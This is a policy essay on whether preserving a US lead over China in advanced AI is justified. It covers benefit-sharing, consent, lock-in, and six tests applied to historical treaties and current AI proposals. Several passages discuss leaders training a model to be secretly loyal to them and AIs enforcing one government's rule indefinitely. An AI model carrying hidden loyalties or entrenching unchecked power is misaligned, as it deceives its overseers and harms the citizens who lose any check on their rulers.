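Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always been limited by their need for people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could remove this limit. It cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. It also argues that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software flaws on its own, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

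The repression in Xinjiang is strong evidence of how the Chinese government treats its own citizens but weaker evidence of how it would treat Brazil or the United States, because a government can be repressive at home without wanting to rule other countries. The hacking example is more relevant, since China already breaks into the networks of foreign governments and companies, although American agencies also spy on foreign networks.

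A better reply is that American voters, courts and newspapers can sometimes stop their government from abusing its power, and Chinese citizens have far fewer ways to do so. This is a good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but not to joint control by several democracies or to limits on everyone.

### Can the lead last long enough?

A lead protects people only if it lasts until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, while Lifland expects the safety work to take many years. Anthropic also describes the competition as "an ongoing contest for advantage" with no finish line. If so, the danger may never clearly pass, and the argument for keeping a lead temporarily becomes an argument for keeping it permanently.

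Rivals may act before the leader reaches AGI. The Cairo Review warns that uncertainty about who is close to AGI could lead the United States or China to consider cyber or physical attacks on the other's data centres. It also notes that Amodei himself said in 2017 that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

MacAskill suggests that a country well ahead of the others would be able to slow down at the right time. When AI began to accelerate its own development, the leading country could keep people involved in the research. It could also choose not to pool its companies' chips, since pooling them would roughly triple the compute available for the largest training runs. But a government would have to recognise the right time and then be willing to slow down. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*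 (Forethought, 2024) points out that a government that has justified its AI programme as a race against China may find it politically hard to stop, even with a bigger lead. The claim that a lead would allow a slowdown has the least evidence of the four.

### Will others benefit?

Economic growth could make sharing wealth very cheap. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn calculate in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018) that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 percent of it would be enough to give every person alive $40,000 a year. They argue that in a world that rich, whether the people in charge are generous at all matters more than how generous they are.

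MacAskill thinks this could even persuade China to let the United States go first. The United States would have to make credible promises to share power and benefits and to respect Chinese sovereignty, and both sides would need a way to verify compliance. He argues that the United States would gain too, because 80 percent of a very large pie is better than an 80 percent chance of the whole pie.

Once the United States had superintelligence, it could break its promise and China could do little about it. Suppose China has a 20 percent chance of winning an open race, and the race carries a 20 percent risk of a disaster that leaves nothing for anyone. China then has a 16 percent chance of getting the whole pie. Suppose that under an agreement the risk of disaster is 5 percent, and China gets a fifth of the pie if the United States keeps its word and nothing if it doesn't.

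If China values a fifth of the pie at a fifth of the whole, it should sign only if it is at least 84 percent sure that the United States will keep its word. But China may value the first slice more than the rest. If it values that fifth at 45 percent of the whole, it needs to be only 37 percent sure. So a government that mainly wants safety and prosperity could accept a rather doubtful promise, but one that wants to lead the world could not.

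The leader can make its promise more believable by handing over something early. MacAskill suggests that American allies build more data centres and factories for the most advanced chips, which would give them bargaining power. Export controls weaken China's bargaining power, so it would have to rely almost entirely on American good faith.

### People who never agreed

Bostrom and colleagues argue that everyone who bears the risks of superintelligence should get a share of the benefits if things go well. Their example is a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI but would still face those risks. They also want policymakers to consider compensating people for the risk itself, because anyone it kills can't be compensated afterward.

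However, compensating people is not the same as having their permission. Someone who takes a neighbour's car and leaves a fair price has still taken it. Bostrom and colleagues stress the importance of consent but fear that advanced AI could make it meaningless. A "super-persuader" might talk almost anyone into almost any deal, so perhaps consent should count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. A small country negotiating with a leading nation that had superintelligence would face the same problem, so its consent would mean more if it signed before the gap became that wide.

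But if every country had to consent, any one of them could block a safety agreement that the rest needed. Delay also harms people who never agreed to it, such as patients waiting for a cure that AI might find. Bostrom and colleagues themselves want governments to be able to act quickly, and to take drastic measures if nothing else would prevent a catastrophe. The lack of consent is a strong reason to give excluded countries benefits and a vote, but a weaker reason to give each of them a veto.

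The same paper lists continuity among its aims. It defines this as avoiding both a greater concentration of wealth and power and a reshuffle in which a country's present rank no longer predicts its future one. Preserving a lead keeps the top country in place but may concentrate power further. Countries near the bottom have little reason to favor that outcome, since they might gain from a reshuffle.

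### Power without rivals

Bostrom worried mainly that a singleton might turn out to be a bad one, because then "all the eggs are in one basket". When one country among many adopts a ruinous policy, some of its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. Bostrom observed that none of this would help under a bad world government. A country so far ahead that nobody could challenge it would be in nearly the same position.

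The leading nation's own citizens would be at risk too. Governments have always needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, which gives citizens some influence over their government. MacAskill warns that even a democracy could become autocratic once it no longer needs human workers and soldiers. Anthropic's argument about repression also applies, since an American president who wanted to rule by force could do without human enforcers too.

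Hadshar and Davidson argue that merging the AGI projects of the United States and its allies into one would make a coup easier in several ways. A merged project would have no Western competitor with similar models, and no commercial pressure to sell its best ones to outsiders. Its leaders could more easily train a model to be secretly loyal to them, because fewer independent experts could expose it. The project would also work more closely with the government. Rules could limit its powers or let other companies sell access to its models, but Hadshar and Davidson doubt that rules would hold once the project was powerful enough to ignore them. Their best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, but they are very uncertain.

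The United States can lead China without merging its companies. MacAskill prefers plans in which several companies share power within the leading country, or several democracies balance one another. Spreading power at home makes a national lead safer, but it also makes the lead harder to use for caution, because competing companies find it harder to slow down together. Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could prevent much of the damage from competition between Western companies. If they are right, it would be better to regulate several companies than to merge them.

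### Arrangements that might never end

The naval ratio lasted less than 15 years, and the atomic monopoly lasted four. Unequal arrangements have usually ended because rulers died, their successors wanted different things, rivals caught up, or new inventions changed the ranking. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that advanced AI could remove most of these causes.

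MacAskill builds on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which uses "lock-in" for any moment after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. The term covers values as well as national advantages. A dominant government that wanted to preserve its constitution forever could train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and make every military and police AI obey it. It could store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single accident would destroy them all. As newer AIs took over the work, it could reload the original to check that their goals had not changed. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain what they meant by the US Constitution.

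Two governments could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs would obey it. An unequal treaty might then last as long as those AIs did.

A government would not need all this technology at the start. It might be secure for just ten years, use them to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A regime with a 10 percent chance of falling in every decade has about a 4 percent chance of lasting 310 years. But if it has a 10 percent chance of falling in each of five successive periods of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 years, it has a 59 percent chance of lasting that long.

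The greatest loss might be the chance to correct moral mistakes. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, as quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, argues that if the world converged on one value system, "there would be much less pressure on those values to change over time". When rivals hold different values, people can compare those values with their own.

These arguments assume AI that can keep its makers' goals for centuries, which nobody can yet build reliably. A government that tried to preserve its rule this way might lose control of the AI instead. Permanence can also be good. MacAskill thinks both sides would probably want some AI-enforced treaties, because these could prevent damaging conflicts. But an unfair treaty does far more harm if it lasts thousands of years rather than 15, so the possibility of permanence makes safeguards much more important than they were in 1922.

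### Unfair terms and equal rivals

A rival may become more dangerous if it considers the terms unfair. Hadshar and Davidson expect that merging the Western AI projects would lead China to speed up and try harder to steal American models. The Cairo Review argues that international safety rules cannot work without China, and that American policy has blocked progress towards them. However, the two governments have since agreed to hold regular talks.

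History only partly supports this argument. Japan accepted the unequal naval ratio for 12 years before giving notice that it would withdraw, and most countries have complied with the Non-Proliferation Treaty even though it allows only some members to have nuclear weapons. Unfairness seems to matter most when a country already has other reasons to leave.

Equality also has dangers, and they may be worse. Besides the pressure to skip safety tests, Bostrom and colleagues warn that developers in a close race may avoid safety methods that make their AI slower or more expensive. Having several projects at the frontier also gives more chances for something to go wrong. If each project independently has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of four projects causes one is 19 percent. A large lead could reduce the pressure, and Hadshar and Davidson agree that a country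 far ahead can go more slowly.

Whether preserving a lead is justified depends largely on whether AI makes it easier to attack or to defend. When defence is much easier, MacAskill notes, even fairly weak countries can defend themselves against stronger ones, so equal rivals could coexist. When attack is easier, each rival has a reason to strike first. Nobody yet knows which of the two advanced AI will make easier.

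The danger of equality between rivals is a strong argument against an unregulated race, but a much weaker one against limits that two equal rivals accept and can verify. Such limits, like a lead, would give them time to be careful. A leader that keeps going at full speed gets no extra safety from its lead, so on safety grounds preserving a lead is justified only if the leader commits to slowing down.

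### Six tests for a proposal

These arguments suggest six questions to ask about any proposal that would preserve a lead:

1. End date: do the unequal terms end by a set date unless the followers agree to renew them, or can a follower end them itself?
2. Decision rights: can the followers block or help to make the decisions that matter most to them?
3. Benefits to followers: do they get something valuable early, without relying on the leader's later goodwill?
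4. Order of concessions: does the leader give something up no later than the followers do?
5. Reversibility: if the terms turn out to be a mistake, can the parties change them and undo the effects?
6. Collapse: if the deal ended suddenly, would each side be about as secure as when it signed?

An end date prevents a government from using one period of dominance to secure the next. Thomas Jefferson thought that every law should expire after 19 years, and MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse after perhaps 20 unless reauthorised. He adds that the limit could instead be an amount of computation, which would help if AI brought decades of change within a few years. Decision rights and benefits address the problem of consent. The order of concessions matters because if the leader concedes last, a follower cannot tell whether it will concede at all. The final two tests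 concern what happens when an agreement fails, including who still has the know-how.

The table answers these questions mainly from the followers' point of view.

| | End date | Decision rights | Benefits to followers | Order of concessions | Reversibility | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaty | Yes: any power can end it after 1936 | Partly: Japan can block changes but not raise its share | Yes: no new American or British bases on most Pacific islands | Yes: all three big navies scrap ships | Yes: navies can rebuild, slowly | Partly: Japan is strong near home, but America can outbuild it |
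| Baruch Plan | No: the stages have no dates | No: no veto over punishment | Partly: science early, know-how later | No: Soviet ore survey before American disarmament | No: nobody can unlearn where the ore is | No at first; partly once several countries have plants |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | No: indefinite since 1995 | No: each nuclear power can block amendments | Yes: civilian technology and unarmed neighbours | No: the others renounce bombs, the five promise talks | Partly: members can leave but not change class | Partly: the five have arsenals, but most neighbours start without |
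| Intelsat | Partly: new terms due by 1970, but the old ones stay until then | Partly: Europe can block some major decisions | Yes: satellite service and part-ownership | Yes: members share costs and ownership from the start | Yes: members changed the shares in 1973 | Yes: little danger, though America keeps the rockets |
| Lead-first strategy | No | No: Washington decides | Partly: allies gain, China waits | No: China loses chips before serious talks | Partly: Washington can lift controls, but the lead may persist | Unclear: there is no deal with China to collapse |
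| MIRI's halt | No: it may last decades | Partly: China has a veto, others have no vote | Partly: protection, if the danger is real | Yes: both countries register chips on one schedule | Yes: the chips still exist | Partly: America probably restarts ahead |
| Plan A | Partly: the ceiling rises until about 2040 | Partly: China bargains as an equal, others barely vote | Yes: published research and access to AI | Yes: both countries pause together | Partly: chips go back, published methods do not | Partly: America regains its lead in chips, China keeps the methods |

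Adding up the answers is not a reliable way to predict which agreements will last. The naval treaty does much better on these tests than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has lasted far longer. The tests cover whether followers have good reason to accept the terms, but countries also stay in agreements because leaving would be dangerous or expensive.

Several entries are debatable. One could give the Baruch Plan a "partly" for its end date, since carrying it out in full would have ended the American monopoly. It gets a "no" because Baruch never defined when controls would be adequate. Intelsat's members did renegotiate, but it gets only a "partly" because the United States lost nothing when the deadline was missed.

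The Non-Proliferation Treaty's "yes" for benefits is right for Norway or Mexico but not for India, which wanted protection against a Chinese bomb and would not have got it by signing. The treaty's "no" for the order of concessions is fair even though Washington and Moscow later made deep cuts, because the treaty set no deadline for those cuts and the other members gave up the option of building bombs when they joined.

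Whether the lead-first strategy's effects on China can be reversed depends on whether advantages in AI compound. If they do not, China could recover after Washington lifted the controls. If they do, as Anthropic expects, lifting the controls after several years might make little difference. The danger for China is that the strategy succeeds. If the controls collapsed tomorrow, China would probably be better off, since it would get American chips and keep its own chip industry.

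MIRI's halt is the hardest to judge. If superintelligence would probably kill everyone, preventing it is worth more to followers than any other benefit. If McBride and Thierer are right about the gains from AI, the halt would deprive poorer countries of a technology they badly need. MIRI also left out an end date partly on purpose, because an automatic expiry could restart the race before anyone knew how to make superintelligence safe. MIRI could meet this objection by keeping the ban on large training runs indefinitely but letting the rule that gives only the United States and China a guaranteed say lapse after, for example, ten years unless the other members renewed it.

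Plan A shows that two of the tests can conflict. The United States could not take back research that its companies had published, which counts against the plan on the reversibility test. But this is also why China and other countries could rely on the benefit. A leader that wants followers to trust it will therefore have to give up some things permanently.
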